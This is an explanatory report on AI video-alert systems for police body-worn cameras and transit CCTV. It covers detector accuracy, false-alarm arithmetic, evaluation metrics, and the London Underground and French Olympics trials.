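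A chest camera gives software no constant scene to learn. In half an hour it might film a patrol car, a shop and a stranger's kitchen. A routine conversation in the kitchen would have an unfamiliar background, while a struggle in the station car park could have a familiar one. Software could learn the officer's normal movements instead, but then the first foot chase in a month would stand out whether or not the officer needed help.

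Keita and colleagues avoided this problem by using a general model already trained on a wide range of other material. Their system, OmniEye, divides each recording into 30-second windows and gives the model one frame per second and the sound. The model scores each window from 0 to 1 for how unusual it is and labels it "Boring", "Could be interesting" or "Must absolutely watch". The top label covers events such as serious force, arrests, drawn weapons, medical emergencies and pursuits.

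The researchers ran OmniEye on a sample of 1,000 recordings from the more than 90,000 held by Rochester police. Two trained annotators then rated 500 windows without knowing what the software had produced. One rated 90 of them high priority for review. Of the 25 windows that OmniEye scored as most unusual, she had rated 15 high priority, whereas a random 25 would have contained four or five on average.

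That is useful to someone deciding which recordings to watch first, but an alert system can't wait until the end of the day to find the 25 most unusual moments, so it needs a threshold in advance. If OmniEye had sent an alert only for its top category, it would have flagged 15 of the 500 windows. Annotator A considered 13 of those high priority, but the software would have missed the other 77 she put in that group. Adding the middle category would have flagged 168 windows, including 48 of her 90 high-priority ones.

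Not all of these misses were emergencies. An arrest that goes smoothly can be high priority for review without anyone needing help, and possible misconduct may matter to a supervisor the next morning. The Rochester test used real police work, so it is more relevant to patrol than most research on unusual events. But it measured whether software could find footage worth reviewing, and an agency would need another test to learn whether the software could find officers in danger.

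### Detectors for weapons, falls and fights

Software learns to detect an event from examples that people have labelled. To build a handgun detector, researchers collect pictures with and without handguns and train the software to estimate the probability that a new picture contains one. A fight detector works similarly, but needs short pieces of video because a punch and a wave can look alike in a single frame.

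Idrees and colleagues reported accuracy above 90% for recognising actions in easy research datasets and about 60% in difficult ones. They expected the lower accuracy to cause many false alarms in police work. These results are old, and current models may do much better. The gap is still a useful warning that high accuracy on clear clips can be a poor guide to accuracy on unclear ones.

Staging can make the clips easier still. Researchers often ask volunteers to perform the event, because it would be unethical to start a fight or make someone fall unexpectedly. Meng and colleagues noted that people in such videos may exaggerate their actions and leave clear breaks between them, while the researchers provide good light and a steady camera. Footage of a volunteer falling onto a mat in an empty room is much less messy than footage of an officer tripping over a kerb with a suspect on top of him.

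Recent models still have trouble when the view is poor. *BodyCam-VQA* (Gupta, Alex and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 test in which Benschop and colleagues tried small models on surveillance video. The models did well on clear events, such as a fight in the middle of the picture, and worse on noisy or partly hidden ones. Footage of a fight involving the wearer would often be noisy or partly hidden.

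Some methods for finding violence would need changes to work on a chest camera. Gupta and colleagues describe a method called VIVID, which picks out the frames with the most movement because these are likely to contain violence. It then compares a description of the action with legal definitions of crimes. A chest camera moves with the officer wearing it, so the frames with the most movement might come from the officer climbing stairs.

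Almost every American police officer carries a gun, so a weapon detector could correctly send an alert each time the wearer faced a colleague, which would be of little use to an operator. The software would need to tell whether someone was holding the gun and whether that person was an officer, even when the gun occupies only a few pixels. OmniEye records separately whether a weapon is visible and whether someone has drawn it, which is sensible, but the Rochester comparison tested OmniEye's categories and ranking, not its weapon detection.

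A fall detector developed for fixed cameras has some chance of working when a bystander collapses in front of the officer, because the bystander may be fully visible. For the wearer's own fall, the motion sensor is again the right tool, though the video stream may help the operator see why it happened.

### Models that describe the scene

A video-language model takes in video and produces text. Unlike a fight detector, it can describe an event that nobody listed in advance. It can also add context, such as whether other officers have arrived.

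Gupta and colleagues, some of whom worked at Axon, tested this approach on recordings that Chicago's police oversight office had released. They took 359 one-minute clips from 40 videos of real incidents and sampled one frame per second. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a first description of each clip. A second model used details from that description to write questions about the scene, and Gemini analysed the video again to answer them. A language model then combined everything into a longer caption.

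In one clip, an officer chased a man, fired a Taser and struggled with him against a parked car for about 20 seconds. The model's first description included the struggle but presented the officer as alone. When asked a follow-up question about other officers, the model inferred from overlapping voices and a few frames that some were present. An operator deciding whether to send help would want to know if other officers were already there.

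Human reviewers judged 86% of the statements in the first descriptions to be accurate. The best version of the questioning method raised this to 91%. But the first descriptions included only 51% of the important events on the researchers' list, and the questioning method raised this to at most 64%.

The omission figures are less certain than the accuracy figures because two language models, one of them Gemini itself, did the scoring. The captions also contained mistakes that could matter in an emergency. For a clip of officers around an injured man at night, the first caption gave the wrong number of officers, and a longer caption placed the man in the wrong yard.

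Gupta and colleagues chose clips with a lot of action, which makes sense for testing descriptions but doesn't measure how often a model would report a fight during a quiet traffic stop. The clips also split incidents into separate minutes, whereas the 1,225 released police videos used in *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025), an earlier project from Rochester, averaged about an hour and a half. A model may classify an officer holding a man's arms as threatening if it has not processed the previous ten minutes, in which the man agreed to go to hospital.

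### Deciding when an alert is due

Most video-language models respond when someone asks a question. Live alerting software has no question to answer, so it must determine both when to produce a message and what the message should contain. VideoLLM-online, a research model published in 2024, was trained to produce either text or a signal to stay silent as each new frame arrived. Its paper reports that it could handle five-minute videos at more than 10 frames per second on a single data-centre processor.

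ESTP-Bench, a 2025 test for first-person video, scores timing as well as content, so a correct answer can lose credit for coming too early or too late. This is much closer to live alerting than a test that gives the model the whole clip first. However, the videos show everyday activities rather than police emergencies, so the test doesn't measure whether software can distinguish an arrest from an assault.

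The Chicago and Rochester systems did not have this timing problem. Gupta and colleagues' software analysed each clip after it had ended, so if a fight broke out in the opening seconds of a one-minute clip, processing would not have begun until nearly a minute later. OmniEye starts a new window every 25 seconds, and each overlaps the previous one by five seconds. If an event happened just after one window closed, the next would finish about 25 seconds later.

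Processing could add more delay. On a consumer graphics card, OmniEye's model produces about nine tokens, or pieces of words, per second. Reusing text from the previous window makes it about 1.5 times as fast. At that speed, it could produce some 330 tokens before the next window was ready, but the record for each window can be up to 2,048 tokens long, which would take about two and a half minutes.

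Keita and colleagues built OmniEye to search and review recordings, so it did not need to be fast. A live version could produce a single yes or no and write the longer description only after an alert. It could also use a faster processor, or shorter windows, which would give it less context. Even so, watching the 60 or so cameras that might be recording at once in a city like Cincinnati would need far more computing power than reviewing the same video overnight.

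Sampling one frame per second also limits what the software can detect, however fast it runs, because a punch can begin and end between two frames. The model may still infer the fight from what follows, such as people wrestling or an officer shouting for help, but it would have less evidence in the first few seconds, when an alert would help most.

### What sound adds

Sound can reveal things the camera misses. In the Chicago clip of the injured man, an officer announced that someone had recovered a weapon, although none was visible. Microphones can also pick up a shout from behind the wearer. But when Gupta and colleagues worked from transcripts alone, they missed physical contact, objects and people's appearance.

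It also matters who is speaking. "Get on the ground" is an ordinary command from an officer making an arrest, but it could mean an emergency if someone is saying it to the officer. Gupta and colleagues gave their model the transcript separately from the video, and it had difficulty telling the wearer's voice from that of someone off camera. Police radios could also cause confusion, since the microphone might pick up a report of gunfire on the other side of the city.

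OmniEye analyses pictures and sound together, partly to find conflicts between them, such as a calm scene with shouting in the background. Separate detectors for pictures and sound might each find nothing remarkable in that case. The idea is reasonable, but the published Rochester scores are for the combined system, so they don't show how much the sound helped. If such a system also inferred anger or fear from tone of voice, the European limits on emotion recognition could apply.

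Live sound is likely to be harder to use than the Chicago results suggest, because people checked those transcripts by hand before the experiment, which nobody could do during an emergency. Corso and colleagues also warned that several people may talk at once in police recordings. This is especially likely during an argument, when it is most important for the software to identify who is threatening whom.

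### What counts as abnormal in police work

Police officers shout, run and restrain people as part of their job. A program that treated these actions as abnormal would correctly detect many of them but find few officers who needed help. Idrees and colleagues compared a murderous assault with a vigorous, friendly hug to show why movement alone is a poor guide. In police video, the harder task is to distinguish an arrest that is under control from one that is starting to go wrong.

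People with relevant training disagree about these cases too. In the Rochester study, annotator A thought 278 of the 500 windows were worth reviewing, while annotator B chose 59. Nearly all of B's choices were also on A's list, so they seem to have had a similar idea of what was important but different thresholds. Even among the 90 windows that A rated high-priority, B marked 47 as needing no review.

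They disagreed about 10% of the labels for windows where nothing notable happened, compared with 60% for handcuffing or restraint and 63% for interactions between officers and members of the public. An alert about conflict would matter most in those last two situations. Software that learned from A's judgements would flag almost five times as much video as software that learned equally well from B's, and each would look inaccurate if tested against the judgements the other learned from.

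Two people are too few to show how police reviewers generally judge footage, but the researchers could not recruit more because the department restricted access. They also held an informal session with police staff, who discussed two traffic stops where drivers refused to get out. Staff interested in procedure thought the stops were similar, while those interested in tactics saw nothing in common. A larger panel might reduce the disagreement, but someone would still have to decide what the alert is for.

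As with Guardian's escalation alerts, an agency would do better to choose events that people can check, such as an officer on the ground with someone on top of them. That definition would miss some dangerous situations, such as a driver quietly reaching for a gun, so the agency might need several definitions, each tested separately.

Information from outside the video would help with the remaining cases. Running is more worrying when an officer has gone to take a witness statement than when the call is about a fleeing burglar. A struggle is more urgent if the nearest colleague is ten minutes away. The control room may already have the type of call and the positions of nearby officers, and software could use them to judge the same footage differently depending on the circumstances.

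## How many of the alerts would be false?

If software checked every stream around the clock and emergencies were rare, nearly all of its alerts would be false, even with a very low error rate. The calculation below uses made-up numbers for a hypothetical control room.

### An invented control room

Suppose the room receives 200 streams and the software judges each one every 10 seconds, which makes 72,000 judgments an hour. Suppose also that one real emergency happens every two hours and falls within a single judgment, and that the software detects 90% of these emergencies. Its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of event-free judgments that produce an alert, is 0.1%.

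In an average hour, the software produces 72 false alerts (0.1% of 72,000) and 0.45 true ones (90% of half an emergency). Precision is therefore 0.45 divided by 72.45, or about 0.6%. Over a day, the room would get about 1,730 false alerts and 11 true ones, and the software would miss about one emergency. If an operator took 20 seconds to check each alert, checking would take 24 minutes of every hour.

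This software is right 99.9% of the time when nothing is happening, so the result may seem odd. The explanation is the base rate. Only one judgment in 144,000 contains an emergency, which gives the software far more chances to raise a false alarm than a true one. The general formula is:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Detecting every emergency would raise precision only from 0.62% to 0.69%. For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0006%, or one false alarm in 160,000 judgments, without the system missing more emergencies. Axelsson similarly found, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, that the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of software that looks for break-ins to computer systems, and that the rate such software needs may sometimes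 be too low to achieve.

Precision also depends on how the event is defined. If the same software looked for heated arguments and there were 20 an hour, it would produce 18 true alerts alongside the 72 false ones, a precision of 20%. That is much higher, but few of those 18 officers might need help. A vendor could raise its software's precision just by choosing a more common event.

### Why one mistake leads to another

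The 72,000 judgments are not independent. If the AI mistakes a coat on a door for a person with raised arms, it will probably make the same mistake ten seconds later. The 72 false alerts might therefore come as 12 runs of six, each from one camera over one minute.

Abdulaziz and Bondarev (2026), in *Auditing Frame-Level AUC in Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, make the same point about UCF-Crime, a large collection of surveillance videos. Frames from one video are so similar that the effective size of a test is closer to the number of videos than the number of frames. They also warn that software may learn to associate certain cameras with trouble and give them constantly high scores, which would amount to a permanent false alarm. A body-worn camera moves on to new scenes, so its runs of false alarms may be shorter, but an officer with a loud voice could set off an audio detector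 throughout a shift.

Suppose the control room required two alerts in a row from the same camera to cut false alarms. If the judgments were independent, both would be wrong only once in a million pairs, and staff would get one false alert about every 14 hours. But if the mistakes came in runs of six, all 12 runs would still trigger false alerts, and every true alert would arrive ten seconds later.

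The same problem affects detection. The software judges a one-minute fight six times, but an attacker's jacket may cover the lens throughout and make all six judgments fail together. A tester therefore has to count whole fights rather than single judgments. Treating the judgments as six independent 90% chances would wrongly suggest that a miss is almost impossible.

### Merging, gating and filtering

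The room has better ways to reduce its workload. It could merge repeated alerts from one camera, analyse only the streams that a sensor trigger has opened (known as gating), or have a second model check each alert before an operator sees it. The table shows the effect of each in the invented room, using assumptions explained below.

| Arrangement | False alerts per hour | True alerts per hour | Precision | Checking time per hour |
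|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert shown | 72 | 0.45 | 0.6% | 24 minutes |
| Runs of six merged | 12 | 0.45 | 3.6% | 4 minutes |
| Only sensor-triggered streams analysed | 1.4 | 0.27 | 16% | 34 seconds |
| Second model checks each alert | 7.2 | 0.43 | 5.6% | 2.5 minutes |
| Runs merged, then checked by second model | 1.2 | 0.43 | 26% | 33 seconds |

Merging saves 20 minutes an hour here because the false alerts come in runs. If they were independent, few would be close enough together to merge. The risk is that if an attack begins while an earlier false alert from that camera is still open, the software may add the attack to the old alert, which the operator may already have dismissed.

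Once software has joined neighbouring detections, further processing may do little to improve precision. *From Frames to Events* (Rashvand, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that look for unusual human movement in fixed-camera video. The researchers grouped consecutive flagged frames into events, then tried smoothing the scores and discarding very short detections. On one difficult set of videos, this raised precision only from just under 10% to between 10% and 11%. They also designed a model to score longer stretches of video. Its precision on another set was about 40%, compared with 26% for the best older model, but it did no better than the older models on the difficult set.

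If triggers keep an average of four streams open and a trigger accompanies 60% of emergencies, gating removes 98% of the false alerts, but the software finds only 54% of all emergencies. The emergencies it misses include those in which the officer can't draw a weapon or press a button. When a drawn gun has already opened the stream, an operator may be watching before the software sends an alert.

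The remaining footage would also be harder to judge. A stream that opens when an officer draws a weapon will contain more shouting and running than an average stream, so the false-alarm rate may go up. If it rose to 1%, the gated system would produce about 14 false alerts an hour and its precision would fall to 1.8%.

The second model in the table keeps 95% of true alerts and rejects 90% of false ones. The 90% figure has to be measured on the first model's mistakes, because a model that rejects nearly all ordinary footage may still accept a hug that the first model mistook for a fight, especially if both learned from the same examples. Using people as the second filter, as Axon plans for Vision's less certain detections, avoids some shared mistakes but means they have to spend time checking alerts instead of the control-room staff.

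### When a doubtful alert is worth sending

An alert that is probably false can still be worth sending if a miss would be much worse than a wasted check. Let p be the probability that an emergency is happening, given what the software has detected. Sending the alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. Sending is the cheaper choice when:

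p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

This rule is usually credited to Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. An alert is then worth sending even when there is a 98% chance that nothing is wrong.

At that ratio, the basic system's alerts, of which 0.6% are true, are on average not quite worth sending, while the merged alerts, of which 3.6% are true, are. The basic system produces 160 false alerts for each true one, so its alerts would be worth sending if a miss were more than 160 times as bad as a false alert. Many police managers would probably set the ratio above 160, because a false alert takes 20 seconds of an operator's time and a miss can leave an officer alone in a fight.

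C_miss should include only the harm that the alert could have prevented. If three colleagues are already beside the officer, missing the alert adds little harm, even if the fight is serious. C_false depends on what the operator does next. Suppose a mistaken dispatch takes two officers away from other work for ten minutes, which is 60 times as much staff time as a 20-second check. If C_miss stays the same, the threshold for sending a car would be 60 divided by 160, or about 38%. A 5% chance of an emergency would justify looking at the stream but not sending the car.

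The rule applies to each alert separately, so a system's overall precision can be misleading. A system with 3.6% precision may produce some alerts with a 20% chance of being true and many with almost none. Sending only the more likely ones would require calibrated scores, meaning, for example, that about 5% of the alerts scored at 5% turn out to be true. According to the documentation for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, this threshold can safely be used without further tuning only if the model's scores are calibrated and the data are representative.

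Fight detectors can easily fail that condition, because developers often train them on footage with a far higher share of fights than patrol cameras record. Suppose half the training clips show a fight and the software gives a new clip a score of 99%. That score means the odds of a fight are 99 to 1 if fights and other scenes are equally common. In the invented room, where one judgment in 144,000 involves an emergency, the same evidence implies a probability of only about 0.07%, far below the 1% threshold.

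The calculation also assumes that every false alarm does the same amount of harm, which stops being true when operators run short of attention. With 24 minutes of checks an hour, one operator is busy 40% of the time, so if alerts arrive at random, a true alert has a 40% chance of arriving during another check. With 600 streams, checks would take 72 minutes of every hour, and one operator could never catch up. Each extra false alarm would then delay the response to a real emergency or a call from the public. If that made a false alarm ten times as harmful, the threshold would rise from 1% to about 9%. These figures leave out any change in how operators respond after many false alarms.

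Some systems could respond differently to weak signals. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, while ignoring them all makes the system useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times. Waiting may be reasonable when a computer account looks suspicious, but an officer on the ground may not have time.

### Why a high benchmark score says little about workload

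Researchers usually summarise the performance of this kind of software with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen frame showing an unusual event a higher score than a randomly chosen normal frame. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Abdulaziz and Bondarev list recent models with published AUCs of about 0.85 to 0.92 on UCF-Crime.

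AUC doesn't depend on how rare the event is. If a tester used a hundred times as much normal footage of the same kind, the AUC would stay about the same, but there would be about a hundred times as many false alarms.

AUC also combines the results for every possible threshold, including thresholds that no control room could use. Two detectors in the invented room could each have an AUC of 0.9. Detector A scores 90% of emergencies above all normal footage and the other 10% below it, so it can find 90% of emergencies with no false alerts. Detector B scores every emergency above 90% of normal footage but below the other 10%. B would have to send 7,200 false alerts an hour to find even one emergency.

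Researchers often pool scores across videos, so a model can earn a high AUC by giving higher scores to videos from places where crimes are common, even if it can't tell when the crime begins. Abdulaziz and Bondarev compared frames only within the same video and found that models with similar pooled results differed widely and sometimes changed rank. Every model they examined also scored normal videos differently depending on features such as resolution and colour. This suggests that switching to a different body-worn camera could change the number of alerts.

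In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) converted AUC into false alarms per hour for a simple detector that compares each frame with examples of normal footage. He tested it on four collections of video from fixed cameras. When the training and test footage came from the same collection, its average AUC was 0.70. With the threshold set to catch 90% of unusual frames, it raised about 26,400 false alarms per hour on a single camera. On footage from a different collection, the AUC fell to 0.50 and the false alarms rose to about 32,500 per hour.

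These are flagged frames from video at ten frames a second, so an operator would receive fewer than 26,400 separate messages. Even if consecutive flags were merged, an alert would be showing most of the time, because the detector flagged the equivalent of 73% of all frames in the familiar scenes. In new scenes it did no better than a program that flagged nine frames in ten at random. Rashidi deliberately chose a simple method that ignores movement over time, so better software should raise far fewer false alarms. The drop in performance between familiar and new scenes is more relevant here, because a body-worn camera enters new scenes all day.

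Counting whole events gives a more useful picture. The three older models in Rashvand and colleagues' tests had AUCs of about 0.62 to 0.64 on the difficult set of videos. One of them found 62% of the 137 events, but about nine in ten of its alerts were false. Part of that error comes from the scoring, under which an alert counted as correct only if it overlapped the event for at least 20% of the total time the two covered. A brief alert at the start of a long fight could therefore count as false even though an operator would find it useful. On the other hand, 17% of the frames in that set showed something abnormal, far more than on an ordinary patrol, where a larger share of alerts could be false.

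### Which figures a buyer should ask for

The most useful pair of figures is the share of emergencies the software misses and the number of false alerts per camera per hour, both measured at the same threshold. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% means little without knowing how often the software judges each stream, because judging every five seconds instead of every ten could produce twice as many false alerts at the same rate.

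The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses this approach to test software that detects activities in video from fixed cameras. NIST's *Draft ActEV SRL Eval Plan 2024* (2024) explains that testers can't count the times the software correctly raised no alert, because continuous video has no natural number of non-events. The tests report the share of activities missed when the software raises 0.1 false alarms per minute. Each alert can match only one activity, so the software can't get credit for detecting several activities with one long alert.

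NIST had previously measured the share of event-free time that the software wrongly flagged. Its evaluation plan (NIST, 2021) reported misses when that share was 2%, or 72 seconds an hour, which could be one long false alert or 36 alerts of two seconds each. According to *An overview on the evaluated video retrieval tasks at TRECVID 2022* (2023), systems tuned for this measure tended to break detections into many small pieces, which overwhelmed the people reviewing them. Counting each false alert separately gave developers a reason to produce fewer, better alerts.

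In the 2022 test, the best system still missed 58% of activities at 0.1 false alarms per minute. That is six an hour on each camera for each type of activity, or 1,200 an hour for one type across 200 streams. The invented room's software does much better, missing 10% and producing 0.36 false alarms per camera per hour. The comparison is rough because the test used actors doing things such as sitting down or picking up an object, and newer models may do better. It still suggests that the invented numbers are not especially harsh. According to a static copy of NIST's website for the tests, the original site is offline and NIST is not accepting entries, so a buyer can't rely on this series to compare current products.

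A buyer should ask the vendor for a trial on the agency's own body-worn video, showing officers and places absent from the training data. The vendor should state how it merges alerts, because merging can change the count several-fold. It should also give the false-alert count for the busiest hour and for the cameras with the most false alerts, because 72 alerts in ten minutes are much harder to handle than 72 spread over an hour.

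The results should also include delay. *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that AUC does not reflect whether an alert comes early or late, and proposes a score that rewards early detection. For a control room, it would be simpler to report the number of seconds between the start of an emergency and the alert, including for the slowest tenth of cases.

Finally, the buyer needs to know how many emergencies the trial contained. If the software detected 18 out of 20, its measured detection rate would be 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. With one emergency in 144,000 judgments, a tester who looked for missed emergencies by reviewing random ten-second clips would probably never see one. It would be better to start with injury reports and radio calls for help, then check whether the software had sent an alert for each.

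## What did staff do when live video alerts reached them?

At one London Underground station, supervisors acknowledged just over 60% of the live video alerts they received, and the number they acknowledged fell towards the end of the trial. In France, staff checked thousands of alerts around the 2024 Olympics and found very few that required anyone to intervene. Both trials used fixed cameras, so they are a better guide to how staff handle alerts than to how well software would perform on body-worn video.

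### The trial at Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL), which runs the Underground, tested its system from October 2022 to September 2023. *Smart Stations*, TfL's end-of-trial review, describes a station in outer London with many passengers, few staff and no lift. The software analysed pictures from about two dozen analogue cameras, which were around 20 years old and had no microphones. TfL did not move the cameras or add new ones.

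TfL and the station's staff chose 11 groups of uses from 77 possibilities. Some alerts followed simple rules, such as flagging anyone who sat on a bench for more than ten minutes or stood over the platform's yellow line for more than 30 seconds. TfL based some of these limits on how people had behaved before suicide attempts on the network. Other alerts covered people on the track or the floor, wheelchair users, weapons and unattended bags.

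The alerts went to the station's supervisors, who had several other programs to watch and only one desktop screen in their office. TfL fixed a large iPad next to that screen and locked it to the alert application, so that a notification popped up with each alert. The supervisor could look at still pictures with blurred faces, add a comment and press one of three buttons. "Valid (Action Required)" meant the alert was correct and the supervisor needed to act. "Valid (No Action Required)" meant the alert was correct but nothing needed doing, for example because the person behind the barrier was a member of staff. "Invalid" meant the alert was wrong.

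TfL had agreed with the trade unions that using the system would be voluntary, and promised not to use it to discipline staff or measure their performance. 25 supervisors and managers used it. Some used it on every shift, while others worked at the station only occasionally and forgot their login details or how the system worked. A small group didn't want to use it.

### How many alerts the supervisors answered

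The system produced over 44,000 alerts in a year and closed 25,000 of them automatically. Most of the 25,000 were probably fare-evasion alerts, which TfL had agreed not to send to station staff because of the risk of violence. TfL had planned for its revenue inspectors to acknowledge these alerts instead, but on some days there were more than 300. Over 19,000 other alerts went to the supervisors, about 55 a day by TfL's figures.

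Staff acknowledged over 60% of all the alerts sent to them, but only 36% of the roughly 4,500 safeguarding alerts, so the share for all other alerts must have been about two-thirds. TfL doesn't explain the gap. Nearly all the safeguarding alerts were about someone over the yellow line at the platform edge or sitting on a bench, and many of these people may have moved or caught a train before a supervisor looked.

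Staff acknowledged fewer alerts in the later months. Alert fatigue might explain this, but supervisors from other stations were also covering shifts, and some of the early enthusiasm may have depended on visits from the project team. The trial had no comparison group that received fewer alerts, so it can't separate these causes.

Staff acknowledged some alerts hours or even days after they were sent. This raised the average response time, so TfL set the system to acknowledge any alert automatically after an hour without a reply. The change lowered the average but did not make staff look at alerts any sooner. It also makes the later data harder to interpret, because the system closed ignored alerts in the same way as alerts that needed no reply. TfL does not give the share of alerts that someone opened within the first half-minute, which would be the useful figure for an officer in a fight.

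Acknowledgements are also an imperfect measure of whether staff helped, because a supervisor could acknowledge an alert and do nothing, or see it and walk to the platform without ever acknowledging it on the iPad. The best evidence of action is that over 300 of the 2,194 alerts about the yellow line, roughly one in seven, led a supervisor to make an extra announcement asking passengers to stand behind it. TfL also reports that supervisors sent staff to people on the track or in closed areas, but doesn't say how often.

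Staff recorded only 1% of alerts as invalid, but the system's precision was probably lower than the 99% this implies. One per cent of the alerts sent to supervisors would be about 190, while bicycles and scooters alone set off 644, and TfL acknowledges that many of those were false. Supervisors may have ignored false alerts or pressed whichever button cleared the screen fastest.

TfL's counts also include simulations. Before launching each type of alert, TfL staff acted out the event at the station, often many times, to train and test the software. For example, a police firearms officer walked around after hours with a machete and a handgun. The system recorded six weapon alerts in a year when TfL knew of no real weapon at the station, so all six may have come from such tests.

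TfL gives no miss rate for any type of alert. Its team looked through recordings for events the software had missed and used the missed cases of fare evasion to retrain it. Fare-evasion alerts then rose sharply, so the software had evidently been missing a lot of fare evasion. Nobody published a similar check for people who had fallen or were in danger at the platform edge.

Sometimes staff received no alerts because the system had broken down. A few days after one launch, staff noticed that expected alerts were not appearing, and the supplier found that one of the two graphics processors had failed. On another occasion, the router used up its mobile data allowance and the system was offline for several days. TfL later created reports showing whether each camera was online. A control room that relied on alerts from body-worn cameras would need similar reports, because an operator who sees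 no alerts can't tell whether nothing has happened or the detector has failed.

### Accurate alerts that nobody wanted

The software looked for litter first, and it correctly detected newspapers and paper cups. But the many alerts frustrated staff, and litter wasn't worth interrupting them for because the station already had a cleaning schedule, so TfL switched the alerts off.

The same thing happened at one of the platform-end gates. Whenever a train terminated at the station, its driver passed through the gate and set off an unauthorised-access alert. TfL removed that gate from the system. Night-shift supervisors asked TfL to turn off all alerts outside opening hours except those for people on the track, because they already knew who was in the station.

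TfL wanted alerts for unfolded bikes and e-scooters, but the software couldn't tell unfolded bikes from ordinary ones or e-scooters from children's scooters. Staff hadn't raised bikes or e-scooters as a concern before the trial. After several months of feedback and testing, TfL turned off both detectors.

Routine arrests on patrol could set off alerts that were correct but useless, like the one for the train driver. Supervisors at Willesden Green could get an unhelpful alert removed because the project team visited often and asked for their opinions. A police force buying a finished product might find that harder, particularly if changing a setting affected every control room using the product.

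### Raised arms as a call for help

TfL wanted to detect aggression but didn't have enough examples to train the software. It chose to detect raised arms instead, because people often raise their arms during a confrontation. The software produced 66 alerts for raised arms. O'Malley writes in *Test tube*, an article for a political magazine, that some came from people who had simply put their arms in the air.

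The change had an unplanned benefit. Staff who felt threatened and couldn't reach a radio could raise both arms to alert the supervisor, who could then call for help. The gesture works much like a panic button, except that staff don't need to carry anything, and it is a clear movement for the software to detect.

Staff using the gesture could not be sure that help was on the way, although O'Malley suggests they could assume it was. Supervisors were free to ignore the system, and the gesture would fail if the supervisor was away from the iPad, a pillar hid the person from the camera or the system was offline. No one reported workplace violence at the station during the trial, so nobody had to depend on the gesture.

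It would also work badly with body-worn cameras. An officer's camera points forwards from the chest, so it would probably miss the officer's arms if they were raised above the head. It could see other people raise their arms, but people facing the police often do that to surrender, so an alert might come as the danger was falling. A distinctive spoken phrase would be closer to what TfL achieved, provided the officer could speak.

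### The French trial and its results by event type

A law passed in May 2023 for the Paris Olympics allowed software to analyse live video at large sporting, cultural and recreational events in France. Four organisations took part in the trial: the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport company RATP and the city of Cannes. They used the software at about 30 events, with some 800 cameras in around 70 places. The most detailed account of the results is *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), by the Comité d'évaluation, which the law created to evaluate the trial.

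The committee found that performance depended heavily on the type of event. The table shows the alerts for which users counted how many were false. Each organisation used its own definitions and settings, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Type of event | User and period | Alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden area | SNCF, 56 days | 893 | 26% |
| Person in a forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 21% |
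| Crowd too dense | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 12% |
| Crowd too dense | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 10% |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, 56 days | 629 | 67% |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 78% |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0% |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 43% |

The software worked best for events that staff could define by marking an area on the picture. For a forbidden area, they drew its outline and the software checked for people inside it. This still took some adjustment, because a person standing safely on a platform can appear to be over the track in a flat image. Reflections, shadows, branches and insects also caused false alarms. Abandoned objects were harder to detect because the software had to determine whether a bag's owner was nearby, and it sometimes mistook benches, puddles or people sitting still for luggage.

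The software's success with forbidden areas depended on cameras staying in one position. SNCF spent almost two weeks adjusting the software before its first events and left out any camera with an optical zoom, because moving the view would move or hide the marked areas. Cannes has nearly 1,000 cameras, but most can turn, so it chose 17 that were fixed or that it could hold still. When someone knocked a camera out of place, errors rose until staff set it up again. A chest camera has no fixed area to mark, so the strongest French results are the least likely to apply to it.

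Results were much worse for the events most like those a body-worn system would look for. The Paris police tried to detect people who had fallen, but the software confused them with objects of a similar size, and the police dropped the attempt before live use. In Cannes, the software mistook a kerb for a person on the ground. The fire-detection software reacted to car headlights, flashing emergency lights and shop signs. Gun detection, which only Cannes tried, improved over the year but still produced many false alarms.

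At Willesden Green, by contrast, the software found several passengers who had fallen and needed help, although it also flagged people sitting at the platform edge and rough sleepers by the entrances. One likely reason is that TfL's team had trained it on falls they acted out in front of the station's own cameras. The French suppliers had to train their software before the trial, because the law did not let them collect trial footage for training. A police force could stage falls to train software for body-worn cameras, but not in every place its officers might enter.

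None of the French systems was set up to detect fights. RATP's staff asked for fight detection after using the system, and SNCF's staff wanted theirs to detect violence.

### How few alerts led to an intervention

RATP put the staff who received its alerts in a separate room. They checked the video, asking a colleague or looking at a neighbouring camera if necessary, and passed only the cases that worried them to the security control post, which decided whether to send anyone. During the Olympics the system raised 2,085 alerts, of which 1,569 were correct. The staff passed on 14, less than 1% of the number of correct alerts, and even fewer would have led to someone going to the scene.

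SNCF's figures for abandoned objects help explain this. During the Olympics, its software correctly detected 102 objects, but 81 of them were cleaning equipment. The Comité d’évaluation calls alerts like these operational false positives, meaning that the software worked as configured but the alert was no use to the operator. It separates them from technical errors, such as mistaking a puddle for a bag. TfL made the same distinction with its second and third buttons.

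SNCF reported seven interventions over the whole trial, six for people in forbidden areas and one for an abandoned object. In one case at the Gare du Nord in Paris, an operator responded to an alert and saw someone on the Eurostar tracks. SNCF said the person had gone under a locomotive. The operator told security staff in the station, and national police officers caught the person further along. The alert may well have prevented a death, so a system with very few useful alerts can still be worth having.

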